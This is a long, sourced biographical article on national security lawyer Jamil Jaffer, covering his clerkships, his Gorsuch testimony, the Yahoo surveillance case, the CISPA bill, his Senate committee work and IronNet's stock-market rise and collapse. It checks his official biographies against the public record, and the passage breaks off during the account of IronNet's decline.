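# Jamil Jaffer: career in national security law, government, business and the National Security Institute

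## Education, clerkships and the outline of his career

Jamil N. Jaffer is an American national security lawyer who founded and directs the National Security Institute (NSI), a research, teaching and policy centre at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School (Scalia Law) in Virginia. He previously worked in the Justice Department, in George W. Bush's White House and for committees in both houses of Congress. He has also held jobs in cybersecurity and investment alongside his academic work.

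People who follow AI policy mostly come across him as a member of task forces and boards. According to *Jamil Jaffer*, his biography on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, he teaches classes on AI and sat from 2018 to 2023 on an AI task force at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It also lists appointments to the Virginia governor's task force on AI and to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Department of Homeland Security panel for studying major cyber incidents. A December 2024 notice in the National Security Institute's *Press Releases* said he would take part in the Virginia task force's first meeting.

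Jamil Jaffer is easy to confuse with Jameel Jaffer, who directs the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and was previously deputy legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Both men work on surveillance and national security, from nearly opposite sides. On 23 March 2017 both testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on Neil Gorsuch's nomination to the Supreme Court. Jamil Jaffer supported Gorsuch. In *Testimony of Jameel Jaffer* (2017), Jameel Jaffer urged senators not to confirm Gorsuch without first examining his views on executive power, and noted that he himself had represented the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping. David Lat added an update to his *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch* (2017), on the legal news site Above the Law, to distinguish the two men.

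### Chronology

No single source gives dates for Jaffer's whole career. Roll Call's *Clerks for New Supreme Court Justice Know Capitol Hill* (2017) gives years for his government posts from 2006 onwards. For the earlier period, the best source is his written testimony for Gorsuch, *Prepared Statement of Jamil N. Jaffer* (Jaffer, 2017), in which he recalled when he had joined his law firm and then the Justice Department. The CISAC biography supplies the years for IronNet and the Hoover Institution. Where a source gives only a starting year, the table uses the start of the next post as the end date.

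| Dates | Post | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2003 and late 2004 | Law clerk to Judge Edith Jones, Fifth Circuit | Federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi |
| Late 2004 to summer 2005 | Associate, Kellogg Huber | Washington law firm specializing in trials |
| Late summer 2005 to 2006 | Counsel, Office of Legal Policy | Justice Department office that develops legal policy and works on judicial nominations |
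| 2006–07, about four months | Law clerk to Judge Neil Gorsuch, Tenth Circuit | Federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states |
| 2007–08 | Counsel in the National Security Division | Justice Department division for counterterrorism, espionage and intelligence matters |
| 2008–09 | Associate Counsel to the President | The White House Counsel's Office advises the president and staff on law |
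| 2011–13 | Senior counsel, House Intelligence Committee | Oversees US intelligence agencies |
| 2013–15 | Chief counsel and senior adviser, Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Handles treaties, sanctions and authorizations of military force |
| 2015–21 | Senior executive, IronNet | Cybersecurity company |
| 2016–19 | Visiting fellow, Hoover Institution | Public policy research centre at Stanford |
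| From February 2017 | Founder, NSI | Research, teaching and policy centre at Scalia Law |
| April to July 2017 | Law clerk to Justice Gorsuch, Supreme Court | Highest US court |
| From 2023 | Venture partner, Paladin Capital Group | Investment firm |

The CISAC biography names no post for Jaffer from 2009 to 2011, between his jobs at the White House and the House committee. It lists several jobs without dates, any of which might belong to that period or a much earlier one: policy adviser to the Virginia congressman Bob Goodlatte, and roles on two presidential campaigns and a presidential transition team.

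Jaffer founded NSI in the middle of his six years at IronNet, so his later posts overlap. The biography places IronNet "immediately prior to his current positions", which suggests that he left the company before starting them.

### Education and first jobs

Jaffer earned a bachelor's degree cum laude from the University of California, Los Angeles, and then a law degree with honours from the University of Chicago. The CISAC biography gives no years for either degree, but the A-Mark Foundation's list *law clerks of U.S. Supreme Court Associate Justice Neil M. Gorsuch* (2022) dates his law degree to 2003.

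As a law student he worked on three journals. He was a member of the University of Chicago Law Review and managing editor of the Chicago Journal of International Law. He was also national symposium editor of the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy, a conservative and libertarian journal that Harvard students run. The last of these fits with a later affiliation, his seat on the executive committee of a Federalist Society practice group on international law and national security. (The Federalist Society is the main network of conservative and libertarian lawyers in the United States.)

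His third degree is a master's with distinction from the Naval War College, the US Navy's graduate school for officers and officials. *Jamil Nazim Jaffer*, his entry in Justia's online directory of lawyers, dates the degree to 2006 and gives its subject as national security and strategic studies. He was working in Washington and then Denver around that time, so he presumably studied part-time. The degree is the earliest sign in his record of a focus on security, which had little to do with his first legal jobs.

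Jaffer joined the law firm Kellogg Huber as a new associate in late 2004 and stayed less than a year. There he met Gorsuch, a young partner with a reputation as a tough litigator, who left for a senior post at the Justice Department in mid-2005. Jaffer has said that a couple of conversations about that move helped persuade him to follow. A few months later he joined a different part of the department, the Office of Legal Policy.

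He went there to work on John Roberts's confirmation to the Supreme Court, then worked on Samuel Alito's, and after both were confirmed he turned to nominees for the lower federal courts. His statement lists these assignments but does not describe his part in them, and the official biographies are equally brief. By 2006, three years out of law school, he had seen two Supreme Court confirmations from the administration's side, and he later took part in a third from outside the administration.

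### Clerk to Jones and to Judge Gorsuch

A law clerk works for a judge for a limited period, researching cases and helping to draft opinions. Tim Meyer, another former Gorsuch clerk, described the job to senators in 2017 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Confirmation Hearing*, 2018). He said judges use clerks as sounding boards, to find flaws in arguments, including the judge's own, and to find and analyse precedent. Judge and clerk usually work closely together for a year or more, he added, and the judge often becomes the young lawyer's most important mentor.

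Jaffer first clerked for Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit, straight after law school. The sources contain almost nothing about the work. Above the Law counted Jones among the "conservative stalwarts" for whom Gorsuch's clerks had previously worked.

After the Senate confirmed Gorsuch to the Tenth Circuit in 2006, he invited Jaffer to Denver as one of his first clerks. Jaffer recalled being reluctant because he had already clerked once and would have to drop everything to do it again. Gorsuch persuaded him within a few weeks, with an argument involving the coming ski season. Jaffer arrived with Mike Davis, who would also be his colleague at the Supreme Court, and Gorsuch took them alpine sledding on the first day.

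Jaffer worked for Gorsuch for about four months, compared with Meyer's fourteen. The short stay matters for judging the testimony that followed a decade later because it was the only time Jaffer watched Gorsuch work as a judge from inside his chambers.

### The Gorsuch nomination

President Trump nominated Gorsuch to the Supreme Court around the end of January 2017, and Gorsuch's former clerks campaigned for him. Wolf (2017), in *Former Law Clerks Herald Supreme Court Nominee Neil Gorsuch's Independence*, reported for USA Today that all of them except two then clerking at the Supreme Court had signed a letter to the Judiciary Committee, so Jaffer would have been among the signatories. In the letter, which Above the Law (2017) posted, the clerks stressed that they came from sixteen law schools and held political views across the spectrum. Former clerk Jane Nitze, who had worked in the Obama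 Justice Department, also appeared in a conservative group's television advertisement, and another, David Feder, took leave from a law firm to help with the confirmation.

Jaffer's most visible contribution was his testimony. George Mason promoted it that morning with a press release, the National Security Institute's *Scalia Law Adjunct Professor Jamil Jaffer* (2017), which offered him to reporters for interviews.

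Jaffer's written statement is a character reference for Gorsuch. It covers Gorsuch's time at the law firm, at the Justice Department and in his first months in Denver. There, Jaffer wrote, he watched Gorsuch change from a passionate advocate for clients into an advocate for the rule of law. The statement becomes more combative near the end. Jaffer wrote that on the night of the nomination he saw protesters outside the Supreme Court with printed signs that left a blank for the nominee's name, and that someone had filled in Gorsuch's by hand. He accused opponents of "cherry-picking a handful of cases" from more than 2,000 decisions.

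Jaffer spoke on the last panel of Gorsuch's confirmation hearing, directly after Sandy Phillips, whose daughter Jessica Ghawi had died in the 2012 shooting at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. Phillips had described the killing in detail and asked whether Gorsuch believed that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, has limits. Jaffer set aside his written text and began by speaking about Phillips. He told the committee that Gorsuch was "the kind of judge that Mrs. Phillips and that Jessie would want".

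Jaffer then named eleven cases in which Gorsuch had sided with people alleging discrimination or harassment, most of them women suing employers. Jaffer's written statement had named none. The list was a reasonable answer to senators' week-long complaint that Gorsuch favoured corporations over "the little guy". It had no bearing on guns, which Phillips had come to talk about, yet Jaffer closed by invoking her and her daughter again.

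Phillips soon objected, asking the chairman to note for the record that the man beside her "does not speak for me or my dead daughter". Later in the session, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, gave Jaffer a chance to clarify. Jaffer apologized to Phillips and said he had not meant to suggest that he spoke for her or her family. Kennedy replied that he had not taken it that way. The full exchange is in the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

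In a later profile of the new clerks, Above the Law remarked that Jaffer had departed from his written testimony "in a way that might have backfired", and linked to a Slate article. In its headline, Slate told readers to watch a Gorsuch defender say that a dead victim of gun violence would support Gorsuch. The transcript supports that blunt description. There is no sign that the remark harmed Gorsuch, and the Senate confirmed him on 7 April by 54 votes to 45.

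Jamil Jaffer's testimony had limited value as evidence about Gorsuch. He could speak firsthand about Gorsuch as a colleague, as a mentor and as a judge in his first four months. For the rest of Gorsuch's ten years on the bench, he relied mostly on published decisions, as the other witnesses did. Jameel Jaffer, who testified the same day, drew on documents from Gorsuch's year at the Justice Department, which showed Gorsuch helping to defend the administration's positions on detention, interrogation and surveillance. Jamil Jaffer's account of Gorsuch's time there, in which he chiefly remembered an infectious enthusiasm for public service, can also be accurate.

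### Three months at the Supreme Court

Gorsuch took office on Monday 10 April 2017, when the court's term was almost over, according to Ballotpedia's *Neil Gorsuch*. Most justices prepare for a term over the summer, but Gorsuch had to be ready by the following Monday for the 13 cases to be argued in the April sitting, as Jaffer explained in *Scalia Law's Jamil Jaffer returns to the classroom*, a university news service article republished by the National Security Institute. Gorsuch had no time to train anyone, so he called back people who already knew how he worked.

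Gorsuch chose Davis, Jaffer, Nitze and Matt Owen as his four clerks. Nitze and Owen had each clerked for another Supreme Court justice. Davis and Jaffer had not, but they had helped Gorsuch set up his chambers in Denver when he first became a judge. Above the Law noted that new justices tend to hire their own former clerks and people with Supreme Court experience. All four had also helped Gorsuch get confirmed, as Roll Call pointed out, so it is hard to separate their hiring from the confirmation campaign.

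Jaffer left in July, after about three months. The A-Mark Foundation puts his departure in August, but it lists the same month for Davis and Nitze and may have used one date for the group. Though short, the job was a real clerkship, and he described working some nights "into the wee hours of the morning". Only Owen stayed on for the next full term. Jaffer went back to teaching, to NSI and to what the university article called a cybersecurity startup.

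### How far to trust the official biographies

This third clerkship is the best documented part of Jaffer's early career. Above the Law reported on 20 April 2017 that the Supreme Court's information office had released a list of clerks that included his name. Much of the rest depends on official biographies published by employers, universities and committees, which are usually based on information the person supplies.

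There are fewer independent accounts of Jaffer's career than published biographies. The biography at Stanford and the National Security Institute's *Jamil N. Jaffer* match almost word for word across long paragraphs, so they are one source, and their agreement doesn't confirm what they say. The differences are small. One gives IronNet about 30 employees when he joined and the other gives 40, and only Stanford's mentions teaching AI. Press reports can repeat the same material. Roll Call, for example, disclosed that it took the dates of his congressional posts from his faculty biography and his LinkedIn profile.

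Shorter accounts of Jaffer's career also omit some positions. The excerpted career summary held by the House Rules Committee (2023) lists his clerkships with Justice Gorsuch and Judge Jones but leaves out the one in Denver. The footnote to his 2017 Senate statement listed his posts at George Mason, Hoover and Stanford but not IronNet, where he had worked since 2015, according to his later biographies.

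Some of the errors come from the institutions themselves. The university article about his return from the Supreme Court has a photo caption that wrongly calls him a "former clerk for Justice Scalia". The article itself is about clerking for Gorsuch, and the A-Mark Foundation list, which records earlier clerkships with Antonin Scalia for two of Jaffer's colleagues, has only Jones and Gorsuch for him. Someone probably confused the justice with the law school named after him. The press release about his testimony got the nominee's middle initial wrong. Outside the institutions, Above the Law first placed Jaffer in the Office of Legal Counsel, the elite Justice Department office that issues legal opinions for the executive branch, and corrected this to the Office of Legal Policy the same day.

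The biographies are decent evidence for Jaffer's job titles. A false claim to have worked in the White House or for a Senate committee would be easy to expose, and where outside records of his clerkships exist, they agree in substance with the biographies. His UCLA degree, honours and journal posts rest on his own account, but there is no particular reason to doubt them. The biographies are weaker evidence of how much he personally did. They call him the "lead architect" of several laws and credit him with helping to lead a landmark surveillance case, but his job titles don't establish whether either claim is true.

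## His government work compared with the public record

Staff lawyers seldom appear in public records. Bills carry the names of the members of Congress who sponsor them, presidential directives go out in the president's name, and neither usually credits the people who wrote the text. Court documents are the main exception, because they often list the lawyers on each side.

The fullest account of his duties is his own, in a long National Security Institute CV where he often claims less than in his shorter biographies. The details that follow all rest on his word. The CV fills the gap in his chronology from 2009 to 2011, when he was back at Kellogg Huber. He worked for Goodlatte in 1999 and 2000, before law school, as a policy aide covering defence, foreign affairs, trade, healthcare and science. At the Office of Legal Policy, he helped with judicial confirmations. According to the CV, he also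 led reviews across several agencies of the rules on chemicals with both civilian and military uses and of how internet providers retain data, and drafted legislation on both.

### The Yahoo surveillance case

Jaffer joined the Justice Department's National Security Division in 2007, as the government was changing how it collected foreign intelligence from American companies. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needed an order from a secret court to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. In August 2007 Congress passed a temporary law, the Protect America Act. It let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorize surveillance of people "reasonably believed" to be abroad, for up to a year at a time, without a warrant for each target. They could also issue "directives" ordering communications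 companies to help.

One company, Yahoo, refused, arguing that the directives violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and sets the conditions for warrants. It said that the government needed warrants, and that even if it did not, the surveillance was unreasonable because no judge reviewed the individual targets in advance. The transcript of the appeal hearing, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re Directives to Yahoo, Inc* (2008), records Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, telling the judges that all the company knew about how an account got on the surveillance list was that an intelligence analyst put it there, and some of the accounts on the list did not exist.

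The secret court ordered Yahoo to comply on 25 April 2008. When Yahoo refused, the government asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), published by Zwillinger's law firm, ZwillGen, put the potential fines at more than $25 million for the first month. DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014) reported the same daily figure from the court papers. Yahoo began to comply under protest and appealed.

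The appeal went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a three-judge panel that had decided only one case before. It ruled for the government on 22 August 2008. Selya (2008) held for the panel in *In re Directives* that the government needs no warrant to conduct surveillance for national security purposes against foreign powers or their agents whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. He reasoned by analogy with "special needs" cases, in which the Supreme Court had excused officials from getting warrants for purposes beyond ordinary policing, such as drug testing school athletes.

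The surveillance still had to be reasonable, and the court found it was. The attorney general had to find probable cause that an American target abroad was a foreign agent, each such authorization lasted no more than 90 days, and rules limited what the government could do with the communications of people it had not targeted. The company had shown no actual harm.

The published opinion is good evidence that Jaffer worked on the government's written argument, since it names him among five National Security Division lawyers "on brief", but it doesn't show how much he wrote. His CV and an older Hoover Institution biography describe him as one of the "primary brief writers". According to his National Security Institute biography, he helped lead the division's work on the case. The opinion lists two more senior officials, Matthew Olsen and John Demers, ahead of him, and Acting Solicitor General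 Gregory Garre argued the appeal. *Reply to Yahoo Inc.'s Sur-Reply*, an earlier government brief by Olsen and Demers, also lists a counsel to the assistant attorney general, with the name removed. This was probably Jaffer, who held that title.

His biographies describe the case as the first in the secret court to be contested by two parties and the second of any kind in the review court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo* supports the claim about the review court. The claim about the secret court is plausible, since that court normally hears only from the government, but it relies on the biographies.

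The government's win was also less complete than they suggest. The government had argued that the company had no right to sue on its customers' behalf, and both courts rejected that. ZwillGen called this right crucial, because without it almost nobody could have challenged such orders. The firm also complained that the government had given the judges a large file of classified evidence that the company never saw. The company therefore could not test the government's assurance, which the court accepted, that it kept no database of information collected incidentally from Americans.

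The public learned little of this at the time. The court released a censored opinion in January 2009 that omitted the company's name. The name became public in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance, and more than 1,500 pages of documents followed in September 2014. In a statement that month, the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that the replacement law, the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, had added protections. For example, a judge rather than the attorney general now had to approve surveillance of Americans abroad.

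### The 2008 cybersecurity initiative

Jaffer's other large assignment at the division is much harder to verify. In January 2008 President Bush signed the top-secret *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54*, which set policy for defending government networks. It put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of protecting civilian federal systems, left the Defense Department to run and defend its own, and created a centre to coordinate between them.

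The directive launched the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a package of twelve projects. *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative*, a summary later published by the Obama White House, describes plans to cut the number of connections between federal networks and the internet and install sensors to detect intruders. Other projects covered research, training, counterintelligence and supply-chain security. One planned system would inspect the full content of traffic entering or leaving civilian agencies' networks and could send alerts, without message content, to the National Security Agency (NSA). Such plans raise questions under surveillance law, which is presumably why the National Security Division had lawyers on the project.

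*White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program* (Aftergood, 2010) quoted the Senate Armed Services Committee's complaint that "virtually everything about the initiative is highly classified". The House Intelligence Committee called the initiative the most important item in that year's intelligence budget request but found the details vague. The directive stayed secret until June 2014, when the NSA released most of it after a five-year effort by a privacy group, according to *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy* (Aftergood, 2014).

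The initiative was therefore real and important, and Jaffer was at the division when Bush signed the directive. His biographies differ on his role. According to his CV, he led the division's team of lawyers working on the initiative, including on the drafting of the directive. According to the short National Security Institute biography held by the House Rules Committee, he led the whole Justice Department's work on it. The CV's narrower account is safer. He also lists a team award from the director of national intelligence for legal work on cybersecurity, which suggests that he was one of many lawyers involved. His biographies also mention that he advised the NSA and the military's network warfare command on offensive cyber operations, and such advice rarely becomes public.

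### The White House

From 2008 to 2009 Jaffer was an associate counsel to the president. Associate counsels work under the White House counsel. They review proposed orders and policies for legal problems and deal with lawyers in the departments. Each typically handles a group of subjects or agencies, and Jaffer handled the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

He also lists himself as one of the counsel's main representatives at the Deputies Committee, the National Security Council group in which the second-ranking officials of the main departments work through policy before it reaches cabinet members and the president. A lawyer at these meetings would hear about most serious foreign policy decisions early, but would advise on the law and would not have a department's vote. The meetings are usually classified, and his biographies are the only evidence of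 what he did at them.

### The Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act

Jaffer's official biographies at the National Security Institute and CISAC call him the lead architect of the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA) and describe it as the "first cyber threat intelligence sharing legislation that was signed into law in 2015", but CISPA never became law.

Jaffer worked for the House Intelligence Committee from 2011 to 2013, under its Republican chairman, Mike Rogers. Rogers introduced the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA) on 30 November 2011 with the committee's senior Democrat, Dutch Ruppersberger. Companies hit by cyberattacks often have information that would help others, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, but they may fear lawsuits if they share it. Intelligence agencies also have useful classified warnings. The bill would have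 let agencies pass such warnings to approved companies. It would also have let companies share information with each other and the government, with protection from lawsuits.

The committee approved the bill 17–1 the day after its introduction. The full House passed it by 248 votes to 168 on 26 April 2012, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Rogers-Ruppersberger Cyber Bill Passes House* (2012). Forty-two Democrats voted for the bill, and 28 Republicans voted against it.

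Privacy groups criticized the bill for several reasons. EPIC's *Flawed Cybersecurity Bill Passes House, Headed for Senate without Privacy, FOIA Safeguards* (2012) warned that it would override privacy protections in other laws and let the government obtain detailed information about internet users from companies. EPIC also objected to a new exemption from freedom of information requests. The ACLU, quoted by CNET, was mainly concerned with whether people's internet records would reach the NSA without a warrant. The Center for Democracy and Technology appeared to have softened its criticism in return for a promise of amendments, which the others thought inadequate.

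Jaffer defended the bill in public. A week before the vote, at an event at the San Francisco headquarters of the technology news site CNET, he said he was "really astounded" to keep hearing that the bill was vague, and he denied that it had a secret agenda (Kerr, 2012, *CISPA cybersecurity bill 'not being rushed through,' aide says*). The complaint that the bill was being rushed had some basis, since the committee had taken one day, but the House then waited nearly five months to vote. At a technology policy conference in Napa, Jaffer said the House was ready to negotiate "if and when the Senate passes anything" (Benton Institute, *House Staffer*).

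The Senate didn't pass anything. President Obama had threatened a veto, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, wrote that the 2012 bill was "never seriously considered in the Senate". Rogers and Ruppersberger tried again in 2013. That April, The Washington Times (2013) reported that their committee had rejected two amendments from the Democrats Adam Schiff and Jan Schakowsky, the only members who went on to vote against the bill. Schiff's would have required companies to take reasonable steps to remove irrelevant personal details before sharing data. Rogers told critics, "This is not a surveillance bill", and said it gave no agency the power to plug into domestic networks and listen.

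He was right that the bill created no new wiretaps, but his answer didn't address the critics' main worry, that companies would hand over personal data voluntarily. The House partly addressed it on 18 April 2013 by adopting an amendment to route information from companies through civilian departments (Congressional Record, *Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act*, 2013). It passed the bill the same day by 288 votes to 127. *House Passes H.R. 624, Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act* (Hutnik, 2013) noted that the White House had threatened another veto. Senate leaders again signalled that they would set the bill aside. The Nation's *CISPA Is 'Dead for Now,' Thanks to a Left-Right Coalition* credited privacy activists, the veto threat and opposition from both parties in the House with stalling the bill.

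The law that did pass came from the Senate. The Senate Intelligence Committee was working on a separate bill by April 2014, and CISPA's sponsors welcomed it in the House Intelligence Committee's *Rogers, Ruppersberger Applaud Senate Intelligence Committee Progress on Cybersecurity Information Sharing Bill* (2014). Rogers left Congress in January 2015. That April, the House passed two new bills on the subject, one from the Intelligence Committee's new leaders and the other from the Homeland Security Committee, whose chairman opened the debate recorded in the Congressional Record (2015). In December, negotiators combined parts of both with the Senate bill and put the result into a large spending package.

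| | CISPA | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rogers and Ruppersberger, in the House | Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, in the Senate |
| Votes | House 248–168 (2012) and 288–127 (2013) | Senate 74–21 (October 2015), then both chambers as part of the spending package |
| Protects companies from lawsuits over sharing | Yes | Yes |
| Exempts shared data from freedom of information requests | Yes | Yes |
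| Makes companies remove personal details | No | Yes, if they know the details are personal and not directly related to a threat |
| Outcome | Died in the Senate twice | Obama signed it on 18 December 2015 |

The two measures are clearly related. The Hoover Institution biography, which dates from soon after the law passed, called CISPA the law's "initial version", which is generous but defensible. The later wording treated the earlier bill as the law itself. The two also differ somewhat in substance. The final law included a version of the duty that Schiff had failed to get into CISPA, and Schiff co-sponsored the Intelligence Committee's 2015 bill. Jaffer had left the House committee more than two years before the law passed.

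In his CV, Jaffer claims to have been the lead architect of CISPA and to have helped build a coalition of "nearly every major industry group" behind it, but he does not claim that it became law. The coalition was real, and Jay Ireland, writing on a law firm's privacy blog, listed Verizon, AT&T, Facebook and Microsoft among the bill's supporters. The press reports show that Jaffer was a senior lawyer for the committee who knew the bill well enough to argue for it before a sceptical audience. He therefore probably played a large part in drafting it, though not necessarily the leading one. His biographies say he "led" the committee's oversight of the NSA and the agencies that run spy satellites and analyse their images, while his CV says only that he "conducted" it.

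### The Senate Foreign Relations Committee

Jaffer moved to the Senate in 2013. His official biographies place all his work there under "Chairman Bob Corker", but Corker, a Tennessee Republican, became chairman only in January 2015, when Republicans took control of the Senate. Until then he was the committee's ranking minority member, and Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, was chairman for nearly all of that time. The National Security Institute CV correctly lists Jaffer as "Republican Chief Counsel" in 2013 and 2014 and "Chief Counsel" in 2015. A minority counsel can draft and negotiate legislation, but the majority decides which bills the committee takes up.

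The first big test came in September 2013, when Congress considered Obama's request to approve strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. Menendez and Corker agreed on an authorization for the use of military force, a resolution that permits military action without a declaration of war. It allowed 60 days of operations, with a possible 30-day extension, and barred ground troops from combat. The committee approved it 10–7, but the full Senate never voted on it after Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Jaffer's biographies say he did much of the drafting, which is plausible because he was chief counsel to Corker, who negotiated the text. Menendez's staff would have done at least an equal share.

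The two Russia sanctions laws followed in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Obama signed the first on 3 April. It provided loan guarantees for Ukraine and ordered asset freezes and visa bans for people who had undermined its sovereignty or committed serious abuses there. He signed the second, the Ukraine Freedom Support Act, on 18 December. It targeted Russian arms exporters and energy projects and authorized military aid, but Obama said when he signed it that he did not intend to impose sanctions under it for the time being. Most of the sanctions that took effect that year came from his executive orders. Congress strengthened both laws in 2017.

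Jaffer also calls himself the lead architect of these laws. Menendez led the Senate work on both as chairman, so this claim is harder to accept on Jaffer's word alone than the one about CISPA. A tougher Russia bill that Corker introduced in April 2014 gives it some support. That bill did not pass, but several of its ideas reappeared in the December law, and Jaffer, as Corker's chief counsel, would be an obvious person to have carried them over.

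The public record gives the least support to Jaffer's biographies where they say he led the drafting of the authorization against the Islamic State (ISIS) in 2014 and 2015. In December 2014 the committee approved a text by Menendez on a party-line vote of 10–8. Corker and every other Republican opposed it, so any draft Jaffer led that year was presumably a Republican alternative. Obama sent Congress his own draft in February 2015. The committee, by then under Corker, held hearings on it but did not vote. Jaffer also lists revisions to the 2001 authorization against al-Qaeda. Congress did not pass them, and the administration kept using the 2001 authorization to justify the war against ISIS.

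His strongest claim about his Senate work concerns the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, because Corker was chairman and lead sponsor when it passed. In early 2015 the United States and five other powers were negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Obama planned to treat the result as an executive agreement, which needs no vote in Congress. Corker's bill required Obama to submit the agreement to Congress for review, normally for 30 days, or 60 if he submitted it between 10 July and 7 September. During the review, he could not lift sanctions that Congress had imposed. The Senate passed the bill 98–1 on 7 May and the House 400–25 a week later, and Obama signed it on 22 May.

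The act's only opponent in the Senate, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, wanted the deal treated as a treaty, which would have needed the support of two-thirds of senators. Under the act, opponents of the deal needed two-thirds of both chambers to block it, because Obama could veto a resolution of disapproval. Supporters of the act replied that Congress would otherwise have had no vote. In September 2015 the deal's opponents won only 58 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate in the Senate, so no resolution reached Obama and the agreement went ahead.

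The act's reporting rules, which required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with the deal, were still in effect in October 2017. President Trump used them that month to repudiate the deal publicly, and he withdrew from it seven months later. Jaffer had already left the Senate. His CV lists only the year he left, 2015, so he may have left before or after the act passed.

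## IronNet and Paladin Capital in company records and press reports

In 2015 Jaffer went from the Senate to IronNet, a cybersecurity company that Keith Alexander had founded a year earlier, after retiring as director of the NSA. Jaffer had already worked with at least two other people connected to the company. Matt Olsen, a co-founder and one of its first presidents, had been a senior lawyer on the Yahoo case, and Mike Rogers, a board member, had been Jaffer's chairman at the House Intelligence Committee. Both names come from an Associated Press (AP) investigation, which the blog post *The Grifting Continues* (2024) quotes at length.

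### What IronNet sold

IronNet had two linked products. The first, IronDefense, monitored a customer's network for unusual behaviour. Traditional security software looks for traces of known attacks, such as a particular piece of malicious code. Looking for unusual behaviour instead can in principle catch new attacks, though it may also raise more false alarms. IronDefense ranked its alerts by risk, and IronNet sold it to banks and energy companies, among others, according to Naraine in *Bankrupt IronNet Shuts Down Operations*.

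The second product, IronDome, shared those alerts automatically and anonymously among a group of customers, such as a supply chain or an industry, according to SPACInsider's *LGL Systems Acquisition Corporation*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that if hackers tried a new technique on one member, the others could prepare for it. IronNet called this "collective defense". It was a commercial version of the sharing that CISPA had tried to encourage, and it depended on signing up many customers, because a small group has few alerts to share.

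### Jaffer's job

Jaffer started at IronNet as vice president for strategy and business development, according to his National Security Institute CV. His title expanded to include partnerships in 2017. In 2019 he became a senior vice president, and his title also came to include corporate development, which mostly means looking for companies to buy. His official institute biography says he worked directly for the co-chief executives, Alexander and William Welch, and helped the company grow to more than 300 employees.

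In his CV, Jaffer claims to have built a pipeline of possible partnership deals worth more than $100 million and possible acquisitions worth more than $300 million. He says partners actually contributed more than $1.5 million in revenue, marketing funds and savings on expenses. No outside source confirms any of these figures.

He also helped promote the company's ideas. The CV lists six op-eds he wrote with Alexander in 2021, including one in Barron's that November arguing for collective defence. They continued to write together after he left, and published another op-ed in December 2023, two months after IronNet filed for bankruptcy.

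IronNet's undated page *John O'Hara* gives O'Hara nearly the same title that Jaffer last held. O'Hara may have succeeded Jaffer or taken over part of his work.

### How IronNet reached the stock market

IronNet raised $32 million in October 2015 in a round led by Trident Capital Cybersecurity, according to Snyder (2015) in Fortune's *Former NSA chief's startup gets $32 million in funding*. Alexander said then that the company already had paying clients. IronNet raised $78 million in a second round in 2018, led by the investment firm C5 Capital, and wanted to expand into Europe, Asia and the Middle East, according to Kleiner Perkins' *IronNet, Founded by Ex-Pentagon Brass, Raises $78 Million Series B*.

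In August 2021 IronNet went public on the New York Stock Exchange by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell with no business of its own. A SPAC sells shares to the public, holds the money in trust and looks for a private company to merge with. The private company's owners exchange their shares for shares in the shell, which usually takes the company's name. This lets the company go public without a conventional share offering. The shell's investors can ask for their money back before the merger closes.

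In a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, IronNet (2021) reported that holders of 92.3% of the refundable shares in LGL Systems, the shell company it merged with, took cash at about $10.03 a share instead of keeping their stock. The refunds took almost $160 million of the roughly $173 million in the shell's trust. Many people buy shares in such shells intending to take the refund, so this is weak evidence of what they thought of IronNet. Other investors bought 12.5 million new shares privately at $10 each, for $125 million. With $11.7 million left from the trust, the merger raised about $136.7 million, according to GovConWire's *IronNet, LGL Systems Complete Merger; Marc Gabelli Quoted*.

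The refunds left only about 1.3 million of the shell's original public shares in circulation. Most of IronNet's existing shareholders had agreed not to sell for 180 days. With so few shares available, modest demand could move the price sharply.

On 14 September IronNet forecast $75 million in annual recurring revenue (income from continuing contracts) for the following financial year. The next day, amid enthusiasm on Reddit, its shares rose from $23.32 to $32.12 and the exchange briefly halted trading in them. The Intercept's *Former NSA Chief Keith Alexander Accused of Pump-and-Dump Investment Scheme* (2022) took these details from a later lawsuit. IronNet's value soon passed $3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Collapse of national security elites' cyber firm leaves bitter wake*. With about 84 million shares outstanding, that implies a price of around $36 a share, compared with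 the $10 private investors had paid a few weeks earlier.

### Collapse and bankruptcy

In December 2021 IronNet cut its forecast to $30 million, and its shares fell 31% in a day to $6.80. The original forecast had relied on winning a few very large contracts. Board documents obtained by AP listed a possible deal worth up to $10 million to protect US Navy contractors and another worth more than $22 million with the government of Kuwait, according to a passage quoted by the forum commenter alephnerd.

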